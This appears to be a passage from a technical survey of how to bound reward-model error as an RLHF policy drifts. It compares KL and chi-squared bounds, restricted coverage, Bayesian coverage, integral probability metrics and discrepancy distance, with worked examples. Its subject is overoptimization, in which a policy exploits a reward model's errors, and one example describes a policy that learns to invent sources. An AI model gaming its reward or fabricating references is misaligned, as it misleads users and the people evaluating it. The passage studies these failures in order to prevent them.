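Both basic bounds describe the worst possible error function for a given change in policy. The chi-squared bound is exact only when the reward error minus its average is proportional to $w-1$. The inequality behind the KL bound is exact only when the function $F$ equals the log density ratio plus a constant. In either case, the reward model would have to make its largest errors on the responses whose probability grew the most.

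Optimization does push policies in this direction, so the worst case is not absurd. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's log density ratio is proportional to the score. The KL bound is therefore close to exact for the score, and Mroueh notes that experimental curves often lie near it. But the score is the sum of the true reward and the error, and only the error causes trouble. For small steps along the path of best policies, with errors close to normally distributed, the average error changes by the KL bound multiplied by the correlation between error and score. If that correlation is 0.3, the bound is more than three times the actual change, and if it is zero, the average error doesn't change, whatever the KL.

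Real training also produces drift unrelated to the score. For example, a policy might make twenty independent style choices, such as whether to use contractions or how to format a list. The reference policy makes each choice a particular way half the time, and the trained policy always makes it that way. Each choice adds $\log 2$ to KL, for 13.9 nats in total. Chi-squared roughly doubles with each choice and ends at about a million. If the choices don't affect the reward error, the average error stays the same, yet the chi-squared bound allows it to change by 1,024 standard deviations.

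The reward model would reach that limit only if its error were huge on answers that match all twenty choices, and exactly the same on answers that match nineteen as on answers that match none. A score computed as a weighted sum of a few thousand learned features is unlikely to behave like this, but a density ratio does not depend on how the score is computed.

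## Theory: coverage limited to what the reward class can express

Restricted coverage measures how wrong a function in the reward class could be about the new policy while still doing well on the preference data. If the policy drifts in a way that no function in the class can represent, the measure doesn't change, so it can stay small while KL and chi-squared grow. But the theory has to assume realizability, which means that the true reward is in the class.

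### A worst case within the reward class

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition. Suppose each preference pair has one response $y_0$ from a distribution $\mu_0$ and one response $y_1$ from $\mu_1$. For any function $r$ in the reward class $\mathcal R$, let $\delta_r=r-r^*$ be its reward error, where $r^*$ is the true reward. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$, relative to a baseline distribution $\nu$, is

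$$C(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\delta_r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\mu_0,\,y_1\sim\mu_1}\big[(\delta_r(y_0)-\delta_r(y_1))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which $r$ underrates $\pi$ compared with the baseline. It must be a difference because adding a constant to every score doesn't change any comparison. The denominator is the root-mean-square error of $r$'s score differences on the preference pairs. The data would rule out a function that gets many pairs badly wrong, and such a function has a large denominator and therefore a small ratio. The dangerous functions fit the pairs almost perfectly but still underrate $\pi$. The supremum (sup) is the largest ratio over the class, and the outer maximum keeps the coefficient from going below zero.

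The definition counts only underrating because the algorithm that Zhan and colleagues propose handles overrating separately, by discounting high scores that the data don't support. Overoptimization is a problem of overrating, so a drift measure should use the absolute value of the numerator. For linear rewards with no limit on the weights, both versions give the same number. With the absolute value, the coefficient limits how much the average error can change between the baseline and $\pi$. If the coefficient equals 2 and the reward model's score differences on the preference pairs have a root-mean-square error of 0.1, that change is at most 0.2.

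### The guarantee and its conditions

The algorithm first finds the reward function that best fits the comparisons, then keeps every function in the class that fits nearly as well. For each candidate policy, it finds the retained function that rates the policy lowest relative to the baseline. It chooses the policy whose lowest rating is highest. Let $J$ be the average true reward. With $n$ preference pairs and probability at least $1-p$, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of a target policy $\pi^*$ by at most

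$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le c\;C(\pi^*)\;\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/p)}{n}}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class. For linear rewards, $\log\mathcal N$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The factor $\kappa$ accounts for how little information annotators' choices provide when one response is much better than the other. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the Bradley-Terry model gives $\kappa=2+e^R+e^{-R}$, which is about 5 for $R=1$, 150 for $R=5$ and 22,000 for $R=10$. Annotators pick a response that is 5 points better 99.3% of the time and one that is 10 points better almost every time, so telling these gaps apart takes a large number of comparisons.

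Like the single-policy guarantee for chi-squared penalties, this one depends only on how well the data cover the target policy. If the target is the baseline, the coefficient is zero, and the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline with high probability. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using one of the two data distributions as the baseline.

Ordinary RLHF optimizes the policy against the single best-fitting reward instead of carrying out this search, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the search is computationally hard in general and suggest a version that replaces the constraint on reward functions with a penalty.

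When $\nu=\mu_1$, the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest density ratio between $\pi$ and $\mu_0$, and it can reach that limit if the class contains every function. In the common case where both responses in a pair come from $\mu$ and the baseline is also $\mu$, the coefficient for the class of all functions is exactly $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)/2}$, by the Cauchy-Schwarz argument behind the chi-squared bound. Restricted coverage is therefore a chi-squared measure that excludes most of the possible error functions.

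Removing them matters most for long outputs. Zhan and colleagues construct examples in which no single step has a density ratio above $C$, but a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) of $H$ steps has a ratio of $C^H$. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the data did, the whole response becomes 190 million times as likely, and the limit on the coefficient is about 13,800.

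The smaller per-step ratio cannot simply replace it. Zhan and colleagues prove that, for any per-step limit above 1, there are problems in which every learner falls short by a fixed amount, no matter how many comparisons it has. This holds even when the reward is a sum of per-step rewards, because annotators judge only whole trajectories. Any improvement requires further assumptions, such as a limit on which reward functions are possible.

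### Linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the linear reward $r(y)=\eta^\top\phi(y)$ with fixed features. Let $\Delta=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_\nu[\phi]$ be the shift in average features, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $(\phi(y_1)-\phi(y_0))(\phi(y_1)-\phi(y_0))^\top$ over the preference pairs. Then restricted coverage is

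$$C_{\mathrm{lin}}(\pi)=\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}.$$

To see why, suppose the learned weights differ from the true ones by a vector $e$. The average error changes by $e^\top\Delta$, and the root-mean-square error on the pairs is $\sqrt{e^\top\Sigma e}$. The ratio of the two is largest when $e$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, which gives the formula. The formula doesn't depend on the true weights, so engineers can compute it from features without new labels. It is a Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to shifts in directions where the training pairs differed little.

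The summary example shows how the coverage coefficient detects missing data. With features $n$ and $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of sentences, every comparison between one- and two-sentence summaries has the feature difference $(1,3)$. A policy that writes three-sentence summaries shifts the average features by $(1.5,\,6.5)$ from an even mix of one and two sentences. That shift is not a multiple of $(1,3)$, so the coefficient is infinite if the data contain only these comparisons. If half the comparisons were between two- and three-sentence summaries instead, the coefficient would be 1.6.

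The choice of baseline also matters for the linear formula. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first feature is always 1, so comparisons provide no information about its weight. If the feature shift is measured from zero, the reward for always giving the first response seems to depend on this unknown weight, and the coefficient is unbounded. If the shift is measured from the second response, the coefficient is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest measuring from the most common feature vector in the data.

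Zhu and colleagues also use the coefficient as a penalty. Their pessimistic objective is the policy's average score, relative to the baseline, minus the coefficient times a margin for uncertainty in the fitted weights. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which maximizing the fitted reward without this penalty loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons there are. With the penalty, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They also propose using the formula to choose which labels to collect next, by comparing the two responses whose feature difference past comparisons cover least.

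### One visible feature and a hundred invisible ones

A Gaussian example shows how much restricted coverage and KL can differ. Each response has one reward feature, which determines the reward model's score, and 100 style features, which don't affect it. Under the reward-training distribution $\mu$, all 101 features are independent standard normals. Both responses in each preference pair come from $\mu$, which is also the baseline. The new policy raises the mean of the reward feature to 1 and the mean of each style feature to 0.5, and leaves the standard deviations unchanged.

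For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, shifting the mean by $m$ adds $m^2/2$ to KL. The reward feature contributes 0.5 nats and each style feature 0.125, so KL is 13 nats, of which 12.5 come from style. In the preference pairs, the difference in the reward feature between the two responses has variance 2, so restricted coverage is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. This should be compared with the square root of KL, 3.6, because coverage is proportional to the size of the shift, while KL is proportional to its square.

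Without the style features, KL would be 0.5 and its square root would be 0.71, the same as $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$, so the whole gap between 0.71 and 3.6 comes from features that the reward model does not use. For any number of features, $C_{\mathrm{lin}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as long as the reward class contains all linear functions of them, the features are normally distributed, and the policy shifts their means without changing their covariance $S$, because then KL equals $\tfrac12\Delta^\top S^{-1}\Delta$ and $\Sigma=2S$.

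If the learned weight on the reward feature is too high by 0.2 and the true reward depends only on that feature, the average error rises by 0.2, which exactly equals the restricted coverage bound. The KL bound is 1.02, and the chi-squared bound is about 88,000.

The result depends heavily on the class, as the same shift shows:

| Functions in the reward class | Restricted coverage |
|---|---|
| Linear in the reward feature | 0.71 |
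| Any function of the reward feature | 0.93 |
| Linear in all 101 features | 3.6 |
| Quadratic in all 101 features | 13.5 |
| Any function of all 101 features | 313,000 |

The coefficient increases only slightly when the reward class includes nonlinear functions of the one visible feature, but it becomes very large when the style features can interact, because a function's errors can then be concentrated on responses that combine many slightly unusual choices. With no restriction on the reward class, the coefficient equals $\sqrt{\chi^2/2}$.

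### When the true reward depends on style

Now suppose people do care about style, and the true reward is the reward feature minus three times the first style feature. The policy gains 1 point from the reward feature and loses 1.5 from the style feature, so the true reward falls by 0.5 while the reward model's score rises. Restricted coverage is still 0.71, because the policy and the reward model's features haven't changed.

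Engineers would probably notice this case before training, since the reward model would rank only about 60% of pairs from $\mu$ correctly. A small preference spread over many features is harder to catch. Let the true reward be the reward feature minus 0.04 times the sum of all 100 style features. Under $\mu$, the style part has a standard deviation of only 0.4, compared with 1 for the reward feature. A perfect reward model would predict annotators' choices about 74% of the time, and the one that ignores style would do so about 72% of the time. The policy raises the sum of the style features by 50, which subtracts 2 from the true reward. Overall, the true reward falls by 1 while the score rises by about 0.9.

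KL is 13 nats whether or not people care about style, so it doesn't separate the good outcome from the bad one either, but it still limits how bad the outcome can be. Any true reward can be split into a part inside the reward class and a remainder outside it. Restricted coverage limits the error in the first part, but only a measure that counts changes the reward class can't express, as KL does, can limit the remainder. In this example, the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the style features account for 12.5 nats, so the KL bound allows the remainder to change by $0.4\sqrt{25}=2$ points, which is exactly how much it changes. To use this bound, engineers would need to know how much of people's judgment the reward class misses, and a two-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence of that.

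Defenders of restricted coverage can reply that optimization doesn't directly push the policy along directions that don't affect the score. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective partly supports this, because it keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for any two responses with equal scores. If $\mu$ is also the reference policy in the Gaussian example, the exact solution could raise the reward feature by one standard deviation without changing any style feature.

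But KL would then be 0.5 nats, and its square root would again match restricted coverage. If training left invisible features alone, replacing KL would gain nothing in this example. The case for restricted coverage depends on drift that the exact solution would not produce. Such drift is plausible because each training update raises the probability of whole sampled responses, including whatever style the high-scoring ones happened to have, and people may care about the resulting drift.

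Even the exact solution can do harm through correlations. In the earlier example of invented sources, suppose the reward model's features capture how detailed an answer's references are. In ordinary answers, detailed references usually reflect careful work, so the reward model learns to favour detail. But among the most heavily referenced answers, many of the sources may be invented. A policy that moves toward these answers will invent more sources, even though the score doesn't favour invention itself.

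Under the exact solution, properties the reward class cannot express matter only through the average true reward of reference responses at each score. If that average keeps rising with the score, optimization still helps, even when the reward model misses much of what people value. Optimization becomes dangerous when the average falls at high scores, where preference data contain few responses to reveal the decline. Restricted coverage would register the increase in detail, but it would measure the risk as if the class could express everything people care about.

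### Responses that never appear in the data

Restricting the class can also make learning possible where the density ratio is infinite. Suppose the preference data compare one-sentence summaries with three-sentence ones, and the policy writes only two-sentence summaries, which never appear in the data. If every reward in the class is linear in length, the error at two sentences must be the average of the errors at one and three. An even mix of one- and three-sentence summaries has the same average length as the policy's summaries, so restricted coverage is zero.

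Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, prove a similar result for multi-step problems where the learner has a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. Their learner chooses among functions that estimate future reward and tests each one for consistency from one step to the next. The result still holds when the best policy takes actions that are missing from the log, if the learner can reweight the log so that every candidate function has the same average inconsistency on it as under the best policy.

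They also analyze the case where their assumptions hold only approximately. Their estimate of the best achievable reward is then off by at most the sampling error plus $H$ times the sum of two approximation errors, one for the class of value functions and one for the class of weights, where $H$ is the number of steps. A slightly misspecified class therefore adds only limited error. But the approximation errors depend on the true value function and the best policy, so they cannot be measured directly from the data. One version of the algorithm needs the value-function error as an input. A second version does not, although its guarantee still includes both errors.

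In the summary example, misspecification can cause errors even between known points. With the original true reward of $6n-n^2$, a linear reward fitted to one- and three-sentence summaries gives two sentences a score of 7 instead of 8. The error is small because the policy stays between lengths that appear in the data. Outside that range, as in the earlier move to six sentences, the error grows quickly.

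Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to *The Importance of Online Data*, both RLHF and DPO can generalize to the best responses even if these are missing from the data, provided the function class connects responses suitably. Without such connections, DPO can raise the probability of poor responses.

However, equal averages do not guarantee that individual judgments are accurate. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) uses a stricter measure for some linear problems, the relative condition number. For each direction in feature space, it divides the features' average squared value along that direction under the policy by the same average in the data, then takes the largest ratio. Like the mean-shift formula, it can be finite when the density ratio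 is infinite.

Suppose a policy triples the standard deviation of one feature without changing its mean. The average features don't shift, so $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is zero, but the relative condition number is 9. If the data barely determine that feature's weight, the reward model may start to rank the policy's responses wrongly even though its average error stays the same. The mean-shift formula is therefore too lenient for a reliable region defined by the rate of wrong rankings.

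### Averaging over plausible models

A single implausible function can make a supremum infinite. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the supremum with an average over a posterior, a probability distribution over the world models that remain plausible after seeing the data. A world model predicts the next state and reward for each action. Bayesian coverage is the posterior average of the squared prediction error under the policy, divided by the posterior average of the same error on the data.

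Ni and colleagues prove that the Bayesian ratio never exceeds the largest ratio for any single model in the posterior. In their two-model example, one model is slightly wrong everywhere, and the other is perfect on the data but wrong about an action that the data omit. The second model's ratio has a zero denominator, so worst-case coverage is infinite however unlikely that model is. The Bayesian ratio is finite because the first model keeps the average error on the data above zero.

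The same idea, applied to reward models, would turn some infinite answers into useful ones. In the summary example with features $n$ and $n^2$, the comparisons only require the two weights, $a$ and $b$, to satisfy $a+3b=3$. Going from two sentences to three then changes the reward by $3+2b$, which could be any number. If $b$ has a posterior standard deviation of 1, the uncertainty in this change is 2 points rather than unlimited. But these comparisons cannot narrow down $b$ by themselves, so that figure comes entirely from the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. A prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give an uncertainty of only 0.2 points, although the true value of $b$ is $-1$.

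Uehara and Sun's pessimistic learner needs data that cover only the policy it is meant to match. The Bayesian bound proved by Ni and colleagues also requires adequate Bayesian coverage of the policy the learner chooses. Both analyses define error relative to the unknown true model.

The practical benefits may not carry over to RLHF either. In one experiment by Ni and colleagues, the data covered only one of two slot machines. A sufficiently cautious agent always played the known machine, whatever the other one paid. The Bayesian agent tried the unknown machine and switched to it if it paid better, which it could do because it observed real payoffs after training. A language model optimized against a fixed reward model only receives more scores from that model, and these cannot correct the reward model's mistakes.

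### Neural reward models

For a neural reward model, engineers can freeze the features $\phi$ after training and compute $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ from the stored preference pairs and a sample of new responses. With 4,096 features, $\Sigma$ has about 17 million entries, which is easy to handle. But the training pairs will barely vary along some directions of feature space, and dividing by a tiny variance makes the result unstable. Zhu and colleagues address this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction.

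The choice of $\lambda$ can determine whether the measure gives a warning. Suppose the policy shifts the average by 0.01 in a direction where the training pairs have a variance of one in a million. With $\lambda=0$, this direction alone gives a coefficient of 10. With $\lambda=0.01$, it contributes about 0.1. The theory suggests a value for $\lambda$, but that value depends on how large the true weights could be.

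The coefficient alone also doesn't determine the size of the error. It has to be multiplied by the reward model's error on the preference pairs, and the theoretical limit on that error is very loose. With 4,096 features and scores between $-5$ and 5, Zhu and colleagues' formula would require about nine billion comparisons to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, even if its unspecified constant were only 1. In practice, engineers would have to estimate the error from held-out comparisons, but these record annotators' choices, not true score differences.

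Freezing the features also leaves out part of the uncertainty, because different features might have fit the same comparisons equally well. Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features for simplicity and note that their algorithm may not be possible to implement directly when the reward is a neural network. They mention approximations from other work, including the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy. That penalty reintroduces the sensitivity to style that restricted coverage was meant to remove.

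A theorem by Uehara and Sun suggests that having to learn the features may unavoidably weaken the guarantee. It concerns models of how an environment changes, whose features the learner must discover. The bound contains the relative condition number for the true features, multiplied by the largest ratio between the target policy's action probabilities and those of the data-collecting policy. If a whole response counts as one action, the second factor is an ordinary density ratio. The theorem gives only an upper bound and doesn't cover reward models, so a better result may be possible.

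If the reward class instead includes everything a large network could express, the supremum may be close to the one for all functions. In the Gaussian example, it would then be nearer to 313,000 than to 0.71. The supremum over the functions that training would find probably lies between these extremes, but the definition does not account for how likely training is to find a given function.

Another obstacle is that the true reward $r^*$ is unknown. It cancels out for linear rewards, but in general the set of possible errors depends on it. Under realizability, we can replace $r^*$ with a second function $r'$ from the reward class and take the supremum over both functions. The result is at least as large as the original coefficient, because $r'$ can equal $r^*$. In practice, engineers would search for two reward models that agree on the training pairs and disagree as much as possible about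 the current policy. A large disagreement would show that the data do not determine the policy's reward. A small disagreement would be weaker evidence, because the search might have missed a pair that disagrees more, and two models that both ignore whether a source exists can agree completely about an answer full of invented sources.

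## Theory: integral probability metrics and restricted divergences

Searching for two reward models that agree on the old data and disagree about the new policy is one case of a more general method. The method takes a set of functions that assign each response a number and finds the one whose average changes most between the old distribution and the new policy. The size of that change is an integral probability metric (IPM). An IPM is defined using averages rather than a density ratio, so the choice of functions determines what it can detect.

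### Three sets of test functions

For a set $\mathcal F$ of test functions, the metric between the policy $\pi$ and the reward-training distribution $\mu$ is

$$D_{\mathcal F}(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]\big|.$$

If $\mathcal F$ contains every function, the metric is infinite whenever the two distributions differ. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) compares the usual ways of restricting $\mathcal F$.

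If the test functions take values between $-1$ and 1, the metric is the total variation distance. The best test function equals 1 on responses that are more likely under $\pi$ than under $\mu$ and $-1$ elsewhere, so the metric is the sum of $|\pi(y)-\mu(y)|$ over all responses, which ranges from 0 to 2.

The Wasserstein distance requires a measure of distance between responses. Its test functions are 1-Lipschitz, meaning they change by at most 1 per unit of that distance. By a classical theorem, the Wasserstein distance also equals the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn $\mu$ into $\pi$.

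For maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the starting point is a kernel $k(y,y')$, a formula for how similar two responses are. The test functions are weighted sums of similarities to particular responses, with a limit on their overall size. The supremum then has an exact formula,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,z),$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent responses from $\pi$, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent responses from $\mu$. MMD is large when responses resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble responses from the other one.

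In the summary example, $\mu$ is an even mix of one- and two-sentence summaries. Suppose one policy writes three or four sentences and another writes five or six. Both have infinite KL from $\mu$ and the maximum total variation of 2, because neither shares any lengths with the data. Their Wasserstein distances, measured in sentences, are 2 and 4, so only the Wasserstein distance is larger for the policy that has moved further.

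KL and chi-squared belong to another family, the f-divergences, which average a convex function of the density ratio. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only measure in both families, apart from a trivial one that is always zero.

### Reward errors as test functions

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all reward errors that an engineer considers possible. If the actual error $\delta$ is in this set, its average cannot change by more than $D_{\mathcal F}(\pi,\mu)$ between $\mu$ and $\pi$. No smaller bound holds for every error in the set, because some error's average changes by that amount or comes arbitrarily close. The metric is therefore the worst-case change in average reward error.

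Each standard metric corresponds to an assumption about the reward model's error. If the error always lies in an interval of width $b$, its average changes by at most $b/2$ times the total variation. If the error changes by at most $L$ points per unit of distance, the change in its average is at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance. MMD gives a bound only if the error is a weighted sum of kernel similarities, or a limit of such sums, and its size can be bounded.

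Knowing the range of the reward model's errors gives a much tighter bound in the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion response. The policy produces this response 1% of the time, and the reward model overrates it by 100 points. The total variation is 0.02, so an engineer who knows that errors lie between 0 and 100 points gets a bound of $50\times0.02=1$ point, which equals the actual change, whereas the KL bound was 8.5 points. But the engineer has to know the 100-point range, and the training data would almost certainly contain no example of the error.

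For a reward model with fixed features $\phi$, the natural test functions are linear, $f(y)=e^\top\phi(y)$, where $e$ is a possible error in the weights. The size of $e$ must be limited, and the training data provide a limit because a reward model that fits them well cannot have large errors there. The metric therefore allows only functions whose standard deviation under $\mu$ is at most 1, which means $e^\top S e\le1$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the features under $\mu$. The metric is the largest value of $e^\top\Delta$ under this constraint, where $\Delta$ is the shift in average features.

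To find it, let $u=S^{1/2}e$. The constraint becomes $\|u\|\le1$, and the quantity to maximize becomes $u^\top S^{-1/2}\Delta$. This is largest when $u$ points in the same direction as $S^{-1/2}\Delta$, which gives

$$D_{\mathcal F}(\pi,\mu)=\big\|S^{-1/2}\Delta\big\|=\sqrt{\Delta^\top S^{-1}\Delta}.$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1/2}$ is called whitening because it gives the training data the same spread in every direction. The whitened shift is a Mahalanobis distance, and it equals $\sqrt2$ times linear restricted coverage when the two responses in each preference pair are drawn independently from $\mu$.

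Limiting the length of $e$ instead would give the unwhitened shift $\|\Delta\|$, which is the MMD for the kernel $\phi(y)^\top\phi(y')$. Different features can dominate the whitened and unwhitened shifts. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and shifts by 5, while an uncorrelated one has a standard deviation of 0.1 and shifts by 0.3. The unwhitened shift is 5.01 and comes almost entirely from the first feature, while the whitened shift is 3.04 and comes almost entirely from the second. The second feature has moved three standard deviations, to values where the data provide little information about its weight.

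A strict IPM uses a fixed set of functions, but the set here depends on $\mu$, so swapping $\pi$ and $\mu$ can change the metric's value. If the set also includes every nonlinear function with a standard deviation of at most 1 under $\mu$, the metric becomes $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}$, just as restricted coverage becomes a chi-squared measure when the reward class contains every function.

### Estimating the metrics from samples

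An integral probability metric can be estimated from a sample of responses from each distribution by replacing the averages with sample averages. For MMD, this means computing the kernel for every pair of responses and applying the formula. The Wasserstein distance requires solving a linear program with one unknown value for each response and a limit on how far the values of each pair may differ. With 1,000 responses from each distribution, there are about two million pairs.

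Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the error of the MMD estimate shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt m$ in any number of dimensions, where $m$ is the number of responses from each distribution. For the Wasserstein distance in $d$ dimensions, the rate they prove is about $m^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is above 2. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many responses in 10 dimensions and is infeasible in a feature space with 4,096 dimensions. The sample estimate of total variation need not converge at all. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so two samples almost always share no responses, which makes the estimate 2 even if both came from the same policy.

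KL is also hard to estimate from samples alone, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that the estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly. Engineers avoid this problem when they measure KL from the reference policy because they have both models' probabilities. They often lack those probabilities for the responses used to train the reward model, where IPMs have an advantage because estimating them requires only the text.

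A fast convergence rate doesn't guarantee a useful estimate, because the true value may be tiny. In the earlier Gaussian example, the policy shifts one reward feature by 1 and 100 style features by 0.5 each. Sriperumbudur and colleagues give an exact formula for the MMD between normal distributions under the kernel $\exp(-\|y-y'\|^2/2\tau^2)$, where $\tau$ is the distance over which similarity fades. We apply it to all 101 features. With $\tau=1$, the true MMD is about $10^{-12}$, because nearly all pairs of responses are too far apart to count as similar. The standard estimate from 1,000 responses per distribution would be about 0.04 whether or not the policy had moved. With $\tau=10$, the true MMD is 0.30 and easy to detect.

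The whitened shift has a similar problem. With 4,096 features, 1,000 responses from each distribution and an exactly known covariance matrix, chance differences between the samples produce an estimate of about 2.9 even when the two distributions are identical. Engineers can correct for this by subtracting the expected contribution of chance from the squared estimate.

### Discrepancy distance

So far the test functions have been signed errors, which can cancel, so a reward model with an average error of zero may still rank responses badly. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, avoid this by comparing losses, which are never negative. For a class of functions $\mathcal R$ and a loss $L$, such as the absolute difference between two scores, the discrepancy distance is

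$$\mathrm{disc}(\pi,\mu)=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal R}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[L(h,h')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[L(h,h')\big]\Big|.$$

The second function $h'$ again stands in for the unknown true reward, so computing the distance requires no labels. The distance is an IPM whose test functions are the losses between pairs of functions in the class.

Ben-David and colleagues had earlier developed a version for binary classifiers. Two classifiers disagree on some region of the input space, and the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence is twice the largest change in the probability of any such region. The disagreement rate of any two classifiers can therefore change by at most half the divergence. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) explains how to estimate the divergence by training another classifier to tell old examples from new ones, using disagreement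 regions as its decision rules. If the best such rule mislabels 30% of each sample, the divergence is $2(1-0.6)=0.8$, and two classifiers' disagreement rate could change by up to 40 percentage points.

The same idea applies to reward models if each example is a pair of responses and each classifier picks the better one. The divergence then limits how much the rate at which two reward models rank pairs differently can change between the two distributions. This makes it suitable when the reliable region is defined by wrong rankings.

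Discrepancy alone doesn't bound the true error, since the true reward may lie outside the class. Let $h^*_\mu$ and $h^*_\pi$ be the functions in the class that best fit the true reward $r^*$ under $\mu$ and under $\pi$. For losses that satisfy the triangle inequality, Mansour and colleagues prove that any $h$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}L(h,r^*)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi}L(h^*_\pi,r^*)+\mathbb{E}_{\mu}L(h,h^*_\mu)+\mathrm{disc}(\pi,\mu)+\mathbb{E}_{\mu}L(h^*_\mu,h^*_\pi).$$

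The last term measures how far apart the two best fits are. The older bound instead has a term usually written $\lambda$, which is the smallest total error that any single function can achieve on the two distributions. Both terms depend on true rewards under the new policy, which are unknown without new labels. Redko and colleagues' survey marks most of its bounds as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

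The summary example shows how much the extra term can matter. Let the class contain all straight lines with slopes between $-5$ and 5, let $\mu$ be an even mix of one and two sentences, and let the policy write five or six sentences equally often. The line $3n+2$ fits the true reward perfectly under $\mu$, and $30-5n$ does so under $\pi$. With absolute error as the loss, the discrepancy is 40 points. The two lines differ by 16 points on average under $\mu$, so the bound of Mansour and colleagues is 56. For any single line, the average errors on the two distributions add up to at least 4 points, so the older bound is 44. The actual average error of $3n+2$ on the policy's summaries is 16.

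Mansour and colleagues argue that the older bound can count the same errors up to three times, but they acknowledge that neither bound is always better. In this case the older one is tighter. Both are far above the true error and well above any error an engineer would accept, so neither could identify the point at which the reward model became unreliable.

For linear functions and squared loss, Mansour and colleagues reduce the discrepancy to a matrix calculation. If the weight vectors have length at most 1, the discrepancy is four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under $\pi$ minus its average under $\mu$. The earlier example policy, which tripled the standard deviation of one feature without moving its mean, had a linear restricted coverage of zero. If that feature had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the change, its average square rises from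 1 to 9, and the discrepancy is $4\times8=32$.

They also use the measure to reweight the labelled examples, minimising the discrepancy between the weighted data and the new distribution. In one simulation, the labelled points came from a normal distribution centred at $-1$ and the test points from one centred at 1, both with a standard deviation of 2. The correct answer was "yes" between $-1$ and 1, but the classifier could use only a single threshold. Trained on the original data, it put the threshold at $-1$ and was wrong on about half the test points. With the new weights, it moved the threshold to 1 and its error rate fell sharply. Ackermann and colleagues reweight old comparisons for the same purpose, but their method relies on density ratios, which this one doesn't need.

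### Restricting the test functions of KL

KL can also be written as a search over test functions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\sup_{g}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^{g}\big]\Big\}.$$

The supremum here covers all bounded functions, including those unrelated to the reward model. *(f,Γ)-Divergences* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2021) restricts $g$ to a chosen set $\Gamma$, and does the same for other f-divergences with a different expression in place of the logarithm.

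The restricted divergence is never larger than KL, because it searches fewer functions. It is also never larger than the IPM over the same set. By Jensen's inequality, $\log\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^g]$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]$, so every candidate $g$ scores no higher than it would in the IPM. Together,

$$\mathrm{KL}^{\Gamma}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\le\min\big\{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu),\,D_\Gamma(\pi,\mu)\big\}.$$

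Birrell and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the restricted divergence is the smallest possible sum of two terms, one for each stage of turning $\mu$ into $\pi$. The first stage changes the probabilities of existing responses, and KL measures that change. The second turns the result into $\pi$, and the IPM measures that change. Suppose $\pi$ writes only three-sentence summaries, $\mu$ is again the even mix of one and two sentences, and $\Gamma$ contains the 1-Lipschitz functions of length. The sum is smallest when the first stage raises the share of two-sentence summaries to 73%, which adds 0.11, and the second lengthens everything to three sentences, which adds 1.27. The total of 1.38 is below the Wasserstein distance of 1.5 between $\mu$ and $\pi$, while the KL divergence between them is infinite.

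An engineer can adjust the balance between KL and the IPM by making the functions in $\Gamma$ steeper or flatter. The restricted divergence approaches KL as the limit on the functions' size grows, and it approaches the IPM, once rescaled to compensate, as the limit shrinks.

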